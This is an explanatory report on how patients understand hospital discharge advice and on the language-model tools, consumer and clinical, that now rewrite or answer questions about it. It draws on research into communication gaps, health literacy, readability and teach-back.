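# Safety of language models giving patients advice after hospital discharge

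## What advice do patients need after leaving hospital, and which AI systems now give it?

After a hospital stay, patients need aftercare advice on which medicines to take, which symptoms to act on, how to look after a wound, what to eat, how much to move about and when to see a doctor again. Hospitals have long given this advice on paper and in a short talk before the patient leaves, with a phone number for later questions. Hospital staff now use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft and simplify discharge papers. Patients also ask these models questions at home, sometimes attaching their medical records.

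Patients reading this advice are still recovering, often have new prescriptions, and have no clinician with them to notice a mistake. A clear answer might prevent a wrong dose or get them back to a doctor in time, but one that is wrong, or correct but missing something important, can harm them before anyone finds out.

### The first 30 days at home

An ordinary patient might be a 78-year-old woman who lives alone and has spent five days in hospital with heart failure. In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. Medicines have cleared the extra fluid, her breathing is better, and her doctors want to send her home.

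Her stay produces two documents that are easy to confuse. The discharge summary, written mainly for the next clinician, records why she came in, what the hospital did and what it plans. One line might read: "HFrEF, furosemide increased to 40 mg BID, amlodipine stopped, BMP 1 wk." The discharge instructions are for her and should give the same facts in words she can use: take the water pill twice a day, stop the old blood pressure tablet, have a blood test next week. They also cover diet, appointments and red flags, meaning symptoms that call for prompt clinical assessment. In the United States she can usually read both documents through the hospital's online portal, so she may well paste the summary, with its clinical shorthand, into a chatbot instead of the instructions.

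Before a patient goes home, someone should compare the medicines she took before, during and after her stay and resolve any differences, which clinicians call medication reconciliation. A nurse then goes through the instructions with her while she is tired and waiting for her lift. How much she takes in depends partly on her health literacy (her ability to find, understand and use health information) and partly on her condition at the time.

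At home she has to make the decisions herself. On the first evening the amlodipine is still in the kitchen cupboard, with refills left on the bottle. On day three her scale shows three pounds more than the day before. Hospitals commonly tell heart failure patients to call after a gain of two or three pounds in a day, or five in a week, because retained fluid often raises weight before it causes breathlessness. But it is Saturday, and this time she weighed herself after breakfast. On day six she feels dizzy when she stands up. In the second week her knee hurts. Ibuprofen has always helped, but it can make the body hold on to salt and water. By the third week she feels well, is sick of hurrying to the bathroom and wonders whether she still needs the water pill. During these weeks she also has to get to a blood test and a clinic visit. In hospital statistics, an unplanned return usually counts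 as a readmission only if it happens within 30 days of discharge.

She can call several people, but each knows only part of her case. The ward staff know about her stay but are now caring for other patients. Her primary care doctor knows her history but may not have the discharge summary yet. The pharmacist can see her prescriptions. If she has a heart failure nurse, that nurse is probably the best person to call during office hours. At night, she can call a nurse advice line or the emergency number.

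Some of her questions are much harder than others. Any decent leaflet explains what a water pill does, but a system needs her up-to-date record to tell her whether she should still be taking amlodipine. The dizziness on day six could be a passing effect of the new dose or a sign that she has lost too much fluid. Telling which requires a blood pressure reading, probably a blood test, and someone able to judge the results. A system that explains water pills very well can still give dangerous advice about the dizziness.

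### What a language model has to go on

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It produces an answer by making these predictions one after another. Developers train it further to make its answers useful and suitably careful.

The model bases its answers on its training and the text it is given, which consists of the developer's instructions, the patient's question, the conversation so far, and any documents or records the product supplies. If a patient asks whether to skip her water pill because she is dizzy, and the model has no other information about her, it can only answer for people on water pills in general. If the product also supplies her discharge instructions, the answer can take account of the higher dose. If the text doesn't include this morning's blood pressure, the model has to ask for it or answer without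 it.

### Five kinds of system

The first thing to find out about a product is therefore what information it reads. It is about as important to know whether a clinician sees the text before the patient does, and who answers the phone when the product's answer is not enough. The table gives the typical arrangement for each kind of system, though hospitals vary.

| System | What it reads | Who reviews the output | Who is on call behind it |
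|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that rewrites discharge documents | The discharge summary or draft instructions, sometimes more of the chart | A doctor or nurse, where the hospital requires it | The ward or clinic whose number is on the page |
| Question-answering assistant tied to hospital material | Leaflets and protocols that the hospital has approved, sometimes the patient's own instructions | Staff approve the material in advance; nobody checks each answer | The hospital's nurse line, if it has one |
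| Automated check-in by phone or text | The patient's replies, plus a few facts from the record | A nurse reads the replies that trigger an alert | The team that receives the alerts, often in working hours only |
| Consumer chatbot | Whatever the user types or uploads, and a connected record if there is one | Nobody | Nobody; the user must contact a clinician or emergency service |
| Tool that drafts replies for a clinician | The patient's message and parts of the chart | The clinician who edits and sends the reply | The same clinician or practice, at the speed of an inbox |

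A rewriting tool runs once, around the time of discharge. A clinician or the hospital's software gives the model the discharge summary and asks for a plain-language version, which the patient takes home. Any error stays in that text for the whole month. The error may be an omission, which leaves out something the patient needed, or a fabrication, which is a statement that neither the record nor medical knowledge supports. A reviewer can catch both by comparing the draft with the chart, but checking only that the draft makes sense will not reveal an omission such as a missing blood test.

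The hospital assistant stays available after discharge. Most such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up passages in a chosen set of documents and the model answers from them. This keeps the advice close to what the hospital has approved, but approved text can still be wrong for a particular patient. For example, salt substitutes often contain potassium, which is risky alongside several common heart failure medicines, and a general leaflet on low-salt eating may not mention this. An assistant without access to the patient's medicine list cannot tell whether the risk applies to them.

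In an automated check-in, the system contacts the patient first. It calls or texts two or three days after discharge, asks about weight, breathing and tablets, checks the replies against rules set by the hospital, and passes worrying ones to a nurse. Handing a patient from the automated system to a clinician or an emergency service is called escalation. Older versions offered fixed menus ("press 1 if you feel worse"), while a language model lets patients answer in their own words and can ask follow-up questions. The value of the check-in still depends on a nurse reading the alerts promptly. If a patient reports a three-pound weight gain on Saturday and nobody reads the alert until Monday, she may spend the weekend believing that the hospital knows about it.

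A patient chooses a consumer chatbot herself, without the hospital's involvement, and her doctors may never learn that she asked it for advice. It is the system most likely to answer in the middle of the night. Some versions can use a connected record, meaning medical record data that the patient has linked to the chatbot.

Reply-drafting tools are the least visible to patients. When a patient writes to the clinic through the portal, a model drafts an answer, and a clinician edits and sends it. The patient sees it as a message from her doctor. Safety depends on how closely a busy clinician reads a fluent draft. Even if the drafts are good, a portal inbox is a poor place to report breathlessness.

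### Consumer chatbots in 2026

Consumer products have changed fastest. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 and opened a waitlist. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could link medical records and apps such as Apple Health. It listed summarising care instructions among the tasks people need help with, and said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment.

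On 23 July OpenAI began opening the feature to US adults on the web and on Apple's mobile devices, for free and paying users alike. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), early testers had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the feature's separate space, so ChatGPT can now draw on the connected record in any conversation, not only in that space, with the user's permission. This helps a heart failure patient who asks about dinner and needs an answer that allows for her salt limit, but it also makes it harder for her to know which answers used her record. OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), advises users to add "@Health" to a message when the chatbot does not use their data as expected.

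The connected information can include medicines, laboratory results and recent visits. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it, as in the amlodipine example. The patient can correct the entry, but this changes only her ChatGPT profile, not the hospital's list. The connected feature is for the user's own records, and OpenAI tells anyone looking into another person's health to use a separate account, or a separate project with uploaded files. A daughter managing her mother's tablets from her own account would therefore have to rely on the documents she had uploaded.

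By early November the same help page also described proactive updates, for example when a new medical record arrives. A wider expansion followed that month. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026), published on 17 November, gave no release date for the new versions. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) cited OpenAI's release notes of 19 November and reported that the expansion had begun reaching US users. It covers Android phones, the desktop app and Dots, an OpenAI assistant that acts without being asked and can use connected health data to offer reminders and suggestions. A daily reminder to step on the scale each morning would help the heart failure patient. Such reminders also bring the consumer chatbot close to an automated check-in, but no nurse reads the replies.

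In January 2026, OpenAI reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, based on its own analysis of de-identified conversations. In July it reported more than 300 million. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) gave the July figure as a number of questions, but OpenAI counted people. Neither figure reveals much about aftercare, because both include people asking about recipes and exercise routines. OpenAI's two launch announcements do not give the number of users who connected a medical record, or how many of them had just left hospital.

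Other companies announced health products in the same months. Microsoft opened a waitlist for Copilot Health on 12 March 2026, and The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* quoted the company's figure of more than 50 million health questions a day across Copilot and its search engine, Bing. This figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, which counts people per week. Healthcare Dive noted that some of the questions are about where to find an open urgent care clinic. Copilot Health is now in preview for adult Microsoft 365 subscribers in the United States. According to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, it can search for a user's records through a network of more than 50,000 US provider organisations, and it shows cards with personal observations and suggestions, much like OpenAI's proactive updates. Like OpenAI, Microsoft says its product is not for diagnosis or treatment.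 Anthropic unveiled Claude for Healthcare in January. Amazon gave members of One Medical, its primary care chain, a chatbot late that month and announced in March that all its US customers would get one. Amazon is the only one of these four companies that also runs clinics, so it at least has doctors within the same organisation.

We know less about how patients use such tools over several weeks than about how many use them. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, asked 25 patients with various conditions to keep a diary of their language model use for four weeks and then interviewed them. The participants used the models to weigh up decisions about their care, prepare for conversations with clinicians, make sense of medical terms, and get comfort. Many of those needs also arise in the month after discharge. The study is small, its participants were not specifically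 people just out of hospital, and the researchers had told them at the start that the tools do not replace professional care. It is good evidence of the range of uses, but not of how common each one is. It also suggests that patients use chatbots for more than one-off factual questions, so a patient who asks about dizziness on day six may have been talking to the same chatbot since the day she came home.

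### Tools inside hospitals

OpenAI launched its hospital products on 8 January, a day after ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT for Healthcare is a workspace for staff with templates for discharge summaries and patient instructions, so it is one of the rewriting tools. Staff can also use it to translate education material or adapt its reading level. In *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* (2026), the company said that clinicians "stay in charge" and named eight organisations where the rollout had begun, including AdventHealth, HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The rollout does not show that any particular ward uses the product to write discharge papers, and the announcement does not give the number of patients who have received papers written with it.

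On 1 September OpenAI connected the workspace to Epic, a widely used electronic record system. Clinicians can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, which medicines are different or which follow-ups are outstanding, and the answer cites the supporting parts of the chart. UCSF Health is a pilot partner. The connection is for health organisations, and patients cannot use it. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, it cannot update the record, place orders or message patients, and clinicians remain responsible for checking the record and making the decisions.

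OpenAI's launch announcement, *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, across 4,363 ratings and 27 clinical uses that included medication review and handoff summaries. If the percentage is a share of ratings, about 40 ratings did not judge the response safe. OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own product, and the announcement does not describe what went wrong in those cases. The figure also applies to a setting where a trained reader can check the answer against the patient's chart. It does not measure how safe the same model is for a patient at home, such as a 78-year-old taking amlodipine, who may be unable to check the answer.

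The hospital tools are beginning to do more than read. On 16 November OpenAI announced computer-use agents for ChatGPT for Healthcare in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. These agents are models that operate other software themselves. Such an agent might one day book the heart failure patient's blood test, and a missed booking could matter as much for her as a badly worded leaflet.

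## What do patients fail to learn or understand at discharge?

Suppose the heart failure patient is still taking amlodipine a week after her doctors stopped it. Perhaps nobody told her to stop, or a nurse did but the patient did not realise that amlodipine was her old blood pressure tablet. She may have understood it on the ward and forgotten by the weekend. Or she may have asked her primary care doctor, who had not received the discharge summary and renewed the prescription.

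She takes the wrong tablet in all four cases, but the cases need different remedies. A tool that puts her instructions into plainer words can help with the unfamiliar name, but it can't supply a warning that nobody wrote down or help a doctor who is still waiting for the summary.

Researchers often struggle to tell whether a patient was never told something or was told but did not understand or remember it. If an interviewer phones a week after discharge and the patient cannot explain her diagnosis, the interviewer does not know whether anyone explained it to her. To find out what staff said, someone has to observe the discharge conversation.

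### What staff leave out

Trivedi and colleagues (2023) had observers follow 33 English- and Spanish-speaking patients at two urban teaching hospitals on the day of discharge, for an average of 4.7 hours each. The observers noted how staff handled six parts of the discharge conversation, including medicine changes, appointments, self-care and red flags. *Patient Safety in Transitions of Care* (Shichijo and Ko, 2023) reviews the results. Staff did not tell 82% of the patients which red flags meant they should return to the hospital immediately, 73% what symptoms to expect, or 54% how to manage their condition. Among the 29 patients with medicine changes, 28% did not hear the name and basic function of the change, and 59% heard no reason for it. The study also found that 48% did not learn what their follow-up appointments were for.

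Only two patients received thorough teaching in five or six of the areas. Nurses tended to cover new medicines and appointments, but otherwise the observers saw no clear pattern of who was responsible for what. This probably explains many of the gaps, since a doctor and a nurse can each easily assume that the other will mention the warning signs.

These percentages are rough because there were only 33 patients. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 82% would fit a true figure anywhere from about two thirds to nine tenths. This sample was not random, because the researchers picked patients from a list of planned discharges before noon. The observers would also have missed any teaching on earlier days, although *Many hospital patients aren't getting good instructions before being discharged* (Southwick, 2023) reports that 80% of the patients said they had received none. Shichijo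 and Ko write that staff asked 42% of patients whether they had questions, but Southwick writes that staff did not ask 42%.

Emergency departments show a similar pattern, though some evidence suggests that training can change it. In *Does a Standardized Discharge Communication Tool Improve Resident Performance*, senior physicians watched trainee doctors hold 200 discharge conversations before a short training course and 200 after it. Before training, the trainees discussed medicines in 80.5% of conversations, but changes to daily habits in only 24% and obstacles the patient might face at home in 22.5%. Afterwards, they covered each topic in at least 96.5%. Being observed may have prompted the trainees to cover more topics, so everyday conversations are probably less thorough.

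Doctors describe their own practice much more favourably. In the survey behind *Pediatric Resident Communication of Hospital Discharge Instructions*, 96% of trainee paediatricians said they routinely discussed warning signs with parents. The difference from Trivedi's 82% is large enough to make self-reports look unreliable, although children's wards may well do better than adult ones.

Written instructions have different gaps. *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 sets of instructions from one New England hospital, half of them for patients who preferred a language other than English. Two physicians scored each set from 1 to 4 in six areas. In the English-language group, advice on when to seek help earned 88.8% of a perfect score, follow-up plans 60.5%, and self-care advice 52.5%. Because the lowest possible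 score was 25%, the self-care result is only just over a third of the way from the worst score to the best.

The two studies cover different patients, but together they suggest that written discharge instructions often include warning signs that nobody mentions aloud. They also suggest that when a language model rewrites these instructions, the original will contain most of the warning signs but may have too little detail on diet, activity and daily weighing for the model to work from.

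### What patients misunderstand, and what they forget

Patients can fail to understand even complete teaching. Musso, Perret and Sanders, in *Patients' comprehension of their emergency department encounter*, used physicians as observers, so they knew what each patient had heard. Patients generally knew basic facts, such as whether someone had drawn their blood, but 65.9% had less than good understanding in at least one area, and many did not understand information the doctor had just given them.

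In 2009, Engel and colleagues interviewed 140 adults, or their main carers, after emergency visits in two health systems. They asked about the diagnosis, the care given in the emergency department, the care needed afterwards and the reasons to return, then compared the answers with the medical chart. Of those interviewed, 78% did not fully understand at least one of these four areas, and 51% did not fully understand two or more. Medical Xpress (2008) reported that 34% of the gaps in understanding concerned care after the visit and 22% concerned the symptoms that should bring the patient back, compared with 15% for the diagnosis and its cause.

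If a doctor typed a warning into the chart but never said it to the patient, the chart comparison counts the patient's ignorance of it as poor comprehension. Some of the 78% therefore reflects omissions like those Trivedi's observers saw.

A later study by Engel's group, summarised in The Hospitalist (2013), looked at patients with five common problems that are simpler than heart failure: ankle sprain, back pain, head injury, kidney stone and cuts. Even so, 80% had gaps in their knowledge of home care and 79% in their knowledge of when to return, as quoted in *Patient-Reported Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a 2026 pilot study. More than half had little or no grasp of the return advice. *Older patients' understanding of emergency department discharge information* (Hastings, Barrett and Weinberger, 2011) found that nearly 20% of older emergency patients did not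 understand their diagnosis or how to care for themselves.

In the best-known study of patients after a hospital stay, Horwitz and colleagues enrolled 395 people aged 65 or over who had been admitted to Yale-New Haven Hospital with heart failure, pneumonia or acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart). Interviewers phoned within a week of discharge and compared the patients' explanations with their records. According to I.M. Matters' *Many patients don't understand discharge summaries* (2013), 95.6% said they understood why they had been in hospital, but only 59.6% fully understood their diagnosis. Another 32.2% could describe their symptoms, and 8.2% showed no understanding. Patients in the middle group may be safer than they appear from these figures, because someone who can describe breathlessness and swollen legs may know when to call even if she cannot name heart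 failure. Unclear paperwork was part of the problem, as about a quarter of the discharge summaries did not give the diagnosis in lay language.

In Horwitz's study, 32.6% of patients had an outpatient appointment booked before they left the hospital. Only 43.9% of these patients could recall the details when interviewed by phone. Some had probably forgotten, but the study cannot separate them from patients who never took the details in.

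Estimates of how much patients forget vary greatly. The 2026 pilot study cites a meta-analysis by Hoek and colleagues in which 47% of patients correctly recalled spoken discharge instructions. It also cites Kessels, who reported that patients forget 40% to 80% of medical information immediately after a consultation, and that nearly half of what they retain is wrong. The 40% to 80% range is widely cited. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models as discharge teachers, cites Kessels and two other papers for the claim that 40% to 80% of *patients* forget or misunderstand what they hear at discharge. This changes a share of information into a share of patients and combines forgetting with misunderstanding. The range is better treated as a sign that the problem is large than as a measurement of it.

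Two small studies suggest that much of the gap in patients' understanding is already there when they leave the hospital. In *Patients' understanding of their treatment plans and diagnosis at discharge*, patients had an average of about four medicines each. Only 12 of 43 could list all their medicines and 18 could state their diagnosis, though they had had little time to forget. Marks and colleagues, whose study Shichijo and Ko also reviewed, tested people at discharge and again two or three days later. In the group with ordinary care, 72.5% knew about side effects at discharge, and 75.8% could name at least one on the later call. Neither study tested patients in the third week, when a heart failure patient might start to wonder whether she still needs her water pill.

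### What never reaches the next clinician

A patient who has forgotten her instructions may ask her primary care doctor, who also depends on the hospital for information. In 2007, Kripalani and colleagues reviewed 55 observational studies of how hospital doctors pass information to primary care doctors. The two groups spoke directly in only 3% to 20% of cases. The primary care doctor had the discharge summary at the first visit after discharge in 12% to 34% of cases, and after four weeks in 51% to 77%. The reviewers estimated that missing summaries affected the quality of about a quarter of follow-up visits.

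Many of the summaries that did arrive were incomplete. Across the studies, diagnostic test results were missing from 33% to 63% of summaries, discharge medicines from 2% to 40% and follow-up plans from 2% to 43%. About 65% did not mention pending test results. About 90% did not record what staff had told the patient or family, so the next doctor could not know which explanations to repeat.

The review covered research up to November 2006. Shared electronic records have probably shortened the wait since then, but a result that nobody entered will still be missing. General practices may also not act on a summary once it arrives. *A systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, a review of the risks of discharge letters, cites a study in which general practices failed to make 17% of the medicine changes hospitals had asked for.

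One fix in the Kripalani review was to have patients carry the discharge summary themselves, which sped up its delivery. Patients can now do this with a copy on their phones.

### How researchers measure health literacy

Many of these studies blame poor understanding partly on low health literacy, which researchers measure in several ways. Bailey, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Health literacy and 30-day hospital readmission after acute myocardial infarction*, describe three common tests:

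- The Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM) asks people to read 66 health words aloud. It scores pronunciation, so someone can do well without knowing what the words mean.
- The Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults (TOFHLA) uses short instructions and medical forms to test reading and the use of numbers. Scores run from 0 to 100. Below 60 is inadequate, 60 to 74 marginal, and 75 or more adequate.
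- The Newest Vital Sign hands people a nutrition label and asks them to find and work out information from it, for a score out of 6.

Some researchers ask people about their own health literacy instead of testing it. The Brief Health Literacy Screen has three questions and takes a minute or two. *Effective Health Communication to Reduce Avoidable Readmission*, a 2025 article, recommends a single question about how often the person needs help reading instructions or pamphlets. According to the article, health professionals rarely use any formal tool.

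The proportion of patients found to have low literacy depends heavily on the test used. In Bailey's study of 696 primary care patients in Chicago who took all three tests, REALM classed 21.7% as having less than adequate literacy, TOFHLA 25.7% and the Newest Vital Sign 49.6%.

The usual figure for health literacy in the United States comes from a 2003 survey, which put 36% of adults at the "basic" level or below. Bailey and colleagues explain that people at these levels can do simple tasks, such as finding the date on an appointment slip, but that working out when and how to take a prescription medicine requires the next level up. The figure still appears in current research, including the 2026 study *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*. It is weak evidence of the abilities of today's patients, who are older on average and do more of their reading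 on screens.

Hospital patients probably have lower health literacy than the general public. Shahid, Shoker and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of low health literacy on patients’ health outcomes*, gave the full TOFHLA to 174 medical inpatients in Saskatoon, Canada, near the time of discharge. Half had adequate literacy, 18% marginal and 32% inadequate. Among those aged 65 and over, 45.6% were in the inadequate group. Illness and lack of sleep may well have lowered patients' scores, but patients have to take in their discharge instructions in the same condition.

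### Does low health literacy lead to worse outcomes?

Patients with low health literacy tend to have worse outcomes, but they also tend to be older, poorer and sicker. Researchers statistically adjust their results for these differences to isolate the effect of literacy.

*Health Literacy and Outcomes Among Patients With Heart Failure* (Fabbri, Murad and colleagues, 2020) pooled the available studies. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that, before adjustment, patients with inadequate health literacy had 1.67 times the risk of death and 1.19 times the risk of hospital admission. Adjusting for age, sex, education and other factors (listed by HCPLive) lowered these ratios to 1.41 for death and 1.12 for admission. About three fifths of the extra risk therefore remained for both outcomes, though this is a rough estimate because the two sets of figures may come from different studies. The 95% confidence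 interval for the adjusted admission ratio was 1.01 to 1.25, so its lower end is close to no effect.

Bailey's team found something similar for readmission within 30 days of a heart attack. Of 7,733 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, about 26% of those with low estimated literacy were readmitted, against 21% of the rest. The higher-literacy group's risk was 18% lower before adjustment and 12% lower after it. But the researchers estimated literacy from census data about each patient's neighbourhood, including income, education and race, instead of testing patients, and the estimates agreed only modestly with real tests. About half of the low-literacy group was Black, compared with 7% of the other group. The difference in readmissions may therefore owe as much to poverty and unequal care as to reading.

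Other results are less consistent.

- Rebernik Grah, Lainscak and Farkas (2026), in *General and disease-specific health literacy in patients with heart failure*, followed 126 outpatients in Slovenia for six months. General health literacy went with better knowledge and quality of life until the researchers adjusted for age, education, severity of heart failure and depressive symptoms, and then no clear link remained. A separate measure of literacy about heart failure did keep its link with self-care. Neither measure independently predicted death, hospital stays or emergency visits, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.
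- Shahid and colleagues found that patients with inadequate literacy had three times the odds of returning to the emergency department within 90 days, before adjustment. Their odds of readmission were about twice as high, but the interval ran from 0.95 to 4.27, so chance could explain it. The same paper gives people with inadequate literacy and a college degree a 57% probability of an emergency visit. Only about seven people fitted that description.
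- In *Impact of health literacy and general self‐efficacy on surgical outcomes*, a 2025 study of weight-loss surgery, 30-day readmission was almost the same for patients with inadequate and sufficient reading-related literacy (6.3% and 5.8%).

The most dramatic recent figures, which also deserve the most suspicion, come from *Nursing Complexity and Health Literacy as Determinants of Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 study of 2,280 patients. Of those with inadequate literacy, 50.2% were readmitted within a year and 21.9% died, compared with 16.8% and 2.1% of the others. These comparisons are unadjusted, and a tenfold difference in deaths almost certainly means that the low-literacy group was much sicker to begin with.

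Adjusting for other differences between patients does not always weaken the link between health literacy and outcomes. In *Health literacy and urban–rural disparities*, a 2026 study of people with neurological conditions, the low-literacy group missed fewer appointments in the raw data (13.6% against 19.0%). After the researchers adjusted for age, employment and other differences, low literacy was associated with 64% more missed appointments. Adjusting for education is particularly difficult because schooling is one of the ways people acquire health literacy, so the adjustment may remove part of what researchers want to measure. Without it, they risk attributing to literacy the benefits of the better jobs and safer housing that can come with education.

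The pooled evidence is firmer for death. *Association between health literacy and mortality* combines 19 studies and reports a 25% higher risk with low health literacy, although the difference was 38% in the American studies and only 7% in the British ones, which is compatible with no difference. Some studies adjusted for little more than basic demographics and one illness measure, while others adjusted for wealth, smoking and memory. For readmission, most of the link seems to remain after adjustment in the larger analyses, but it was modest to start with. These associations don't prove that clearer instructions would keep people out of hospital.

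### What a readability score measures

Hospitals often respond to low literacy by setting a target reading level. The usual yardstick is the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A typical instruction for the heart failure patient is "Monitor your weight daily and contact your cardiologist immediately if it increases by three pounds or more in one day." This sentence has 20 words and 34 syllables, or 1.7 syllables per word. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.7 − 15.59 = 12.3, which corresponds to the end of high school.

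A plainer version might be "Weigh yourself each morning. If you gain three pounds or more in one day, call the heart clinic right away." It also has 20 words, but they form two sentences and have only 24 syllables. The grade is 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.2 − 15.59 = 2.5. This version is better, and it also tells her when to weigh herself, which the formula does not measure.

Now change "three pounds" to "ten pounds". The grade stays at exactly 2.5, and she may wait for days while fluid builds up.

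An instruction can be easy to read and still mislead. "Take your water pill as you did before" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 2.3, but a patient whose doctors have just raised her dose would go back to the old one if she followed it. Even if the dose had not changed, "before" could mean before she fell ill or while she was on the ward.

| Instruction | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade | Safe for this patient? |
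|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight warning | 20 | 1.7 | 12.3 | Yes, if she understands it |
| Plain version, three pounds | 10 | 1.2 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Plain version, ten pounds | 10 | 1.2 | 2.5 | No |
| "Take your water pill as you did before" | 8 | 1.25 | 2.3 | No |

The formula is still useful for spotting text that is plainly too hard. Russell, Jacobson and Pavlic (2024), in *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, note that emergency instructions are often written at least four grades above the recommended sixth-grade level. Austad's team used a related formula and rated its hospital's instructions at an eighth- or ninth-grade level. Language models can also miss the target. In *DischargeBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) had models teach simulated patients, with a target of grade 6 to 8. The language of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was at grade 8.5,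 and that of its smaller GPT-5.4-mini was at 10.6.

Some evidence also suggests that wording is not the main obstacle. A National Academies chapter on discharge instructions describes interviews with patients after they had gone home. Health literacy, cognition and confidence in managing one's own care predicted who understood and followed the instructions, but the complexity of the instructions did not. If all the instructions were fairly hard, the interviews could have missed an effect of complexity. Still, lowering the reading grade level alone may help less than hoped.

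### Language, memory and the person who helps at home

An easier reading level does not help patients whose instructions are in the wrong language. In the New England hospital that Austad and colleagues studied, every patient who preferred English received instructions in English, but only eight of the 100 who preferred another language received instructions in that language. The eight included four of the 20 Spanish speakers and one of the 20 Vietnamese speakers, but none of the 20 patients grouped under less common languages.

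One important part of the instructions, the advice on when to seek help, was worse for patients who preferred a language other than English. It earned 80.5% of a perfect score for these patients, against 88.8% for the English group, and only about 73% for speakers of Haitian Creole and Cape Verdean Creole. The researchers had the few non-English instructions translated before scoring, so the scores measure what the instructions contained, not whether patients could read them. Some of these patients also read English well, but those who don't can't use even a complete list of warning signs in English until someone translates it.

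Slator's *US Study Finds that Language Discordance Increases Risk of Hospital Readmissions* describes a meta-analysis that included 18 studies of adult readmission within 28 or 30 days. Adults who did not share the hospital's language had higher odds of readmission. Language models can translate in seconds, so they are an obvious candidate for closing this language gap, provided that someone can check the translation.

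Patients with memory or thinking problems are underrepresented in this research. Shahid's team excluded people with known dementia, Marks's team excluded anyone with cognitive impairment, and Rebernik Grah and colleagues excluded people whose impairment might interfere with taking part. Phone interviews exclude more patients, because they have to be well enough to answer. I.M. Matters makes this point about the Yale results and suggests that they may show a best case. Understanding among patients on a general medical ward is therefore probably worse than most of these studies report. Shahid and colleagues also suspect that some of their older patients had mild, undiagnosed cognitive problems, so a low literacy score may sometimes reflect failing memory.

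For many of these patients, the person who needs to understand the plan is a daughter, husband or neighbour. Research has mostly overlooked these carers. Engel and colleagues interviewed the main carer in place of some patients, but the Yale team did not routinely check what carers knew. A patient who cannot name her tablets may be safe if her daughter fills the pill box each Sunday. It is more worrying when a patient answers every question correctly on the ward but her daughter, who was at work during the discharge talk, keeps filling the box from the old list. In Trivedi's study, staff did not ask 85% of patients whether anything might stop them following the plan, a question that would often have revealed a carer's role.

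### Why "yes" is weak evidence, and how teach-back works

Staff commonly end a discharge talk by asking whether the patient has understood, and the patient says yes. That answer is weak evidence of understanding. At Yale, nearly everyone said yes, including many who did not fully understand their diagnosis. In Engel's 2009 study, patients whose understanding was deficient noticed a difficulty only 20% of the time. In the 2026 pilot study, only 4% to 8% of emergency patients reported poor understanding, a far smaller share than the researchers cited above found when they checked what patients understood.

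Politeness and the wish to go home probably account for some of this. A more basic reason is that patients who misunderstand an instruction feel that they understand it. If the heart failure patient believes that "the water pill" means her old blood pressure tablet, she has no reason to say no when asked whether she understands.

Teach-back replaces the yes-or-no question with a task. It works roughly as follows.

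1. The clinician explains one point in plain words, for example that the patient should stop amlodipine and why.
2. The clinician asks her to explain it back in her own words, and makes clear that the explanation is on trial, not the patient. A nurse might say that she wants to check she has been clear, and ask which tablets the patient will take tomorrow morning.
3. The clinician listens for anything missing or wrong.
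4. If there is a mistake, the clinician explains the point again in a different way, perhaps by picking up the actual bottle.
5. The patient explains it once more. They move on to the next point only when she has it right.

A good question for checking understanding asks the patient to apply the advice. Someone can repeat "call if I gain three pounds" without understanding it. Asking what she would do if she found on a Saturday that she had gained three pounds tests whether she knows whom to call when the clinic is closed. If someone else manages the tablets, that person should explain the advice back. A patient who has an interpreter answers in her own language.

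Teach-back is rare, despite decades of advice to use it. Trivedi's observers saw a senior doctor use it with one of 33 patients, and saw no other use. *Identifying Facilitators and Inhibitors of Shared Understanding* cites earlier observations of emergency discharges in which staff asked 16% of patients whether they had questions, and no doctor confirmed that the patient had understood.

Studies of teach-back show better short-term knowledge among patients. Marks and colleagues compared 55 patients whose nurses used a teach-back programme for new medicines with 52 who had ordinary care. At discharge, 94.3% of the teach-back group knew about side effects, compared with 72.5% of the others, and a similar difference remained two or three days later. Most participants were younger, white, English-speaking and well educated, and the researchers did not test whether they knew their doses. In *Enhancing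 Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs*, a 2025 study with 120 participants, scores for understanding the diagnosis rose by 21.5% and for understanding the treatment by 35.1% after doctors began using teach-back. But the doctors introduced a written summary and a spoken explanation at the same time, and the study compared patients before and after the change without a parallel control group. The results support the combination of all three measures but cannot show how much teach-back added.

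An obvious objection to structured discharge routines is that they take more time. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* (2025) cites a study in which one such routine doubled the length of emergency discharge, though patients still spent less than five minutes with clinicians.

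## Why do patients return to hospital, and how much can better advice prevent?

Better advice can prevent a return to hospital only if the patient, her family or her next doctor did not know, or did not act on, something that could have prevented it. These returns are a small share of the total. A patient who can explain every part of her plan may still be readmitted within a month because her heart has weakened further.

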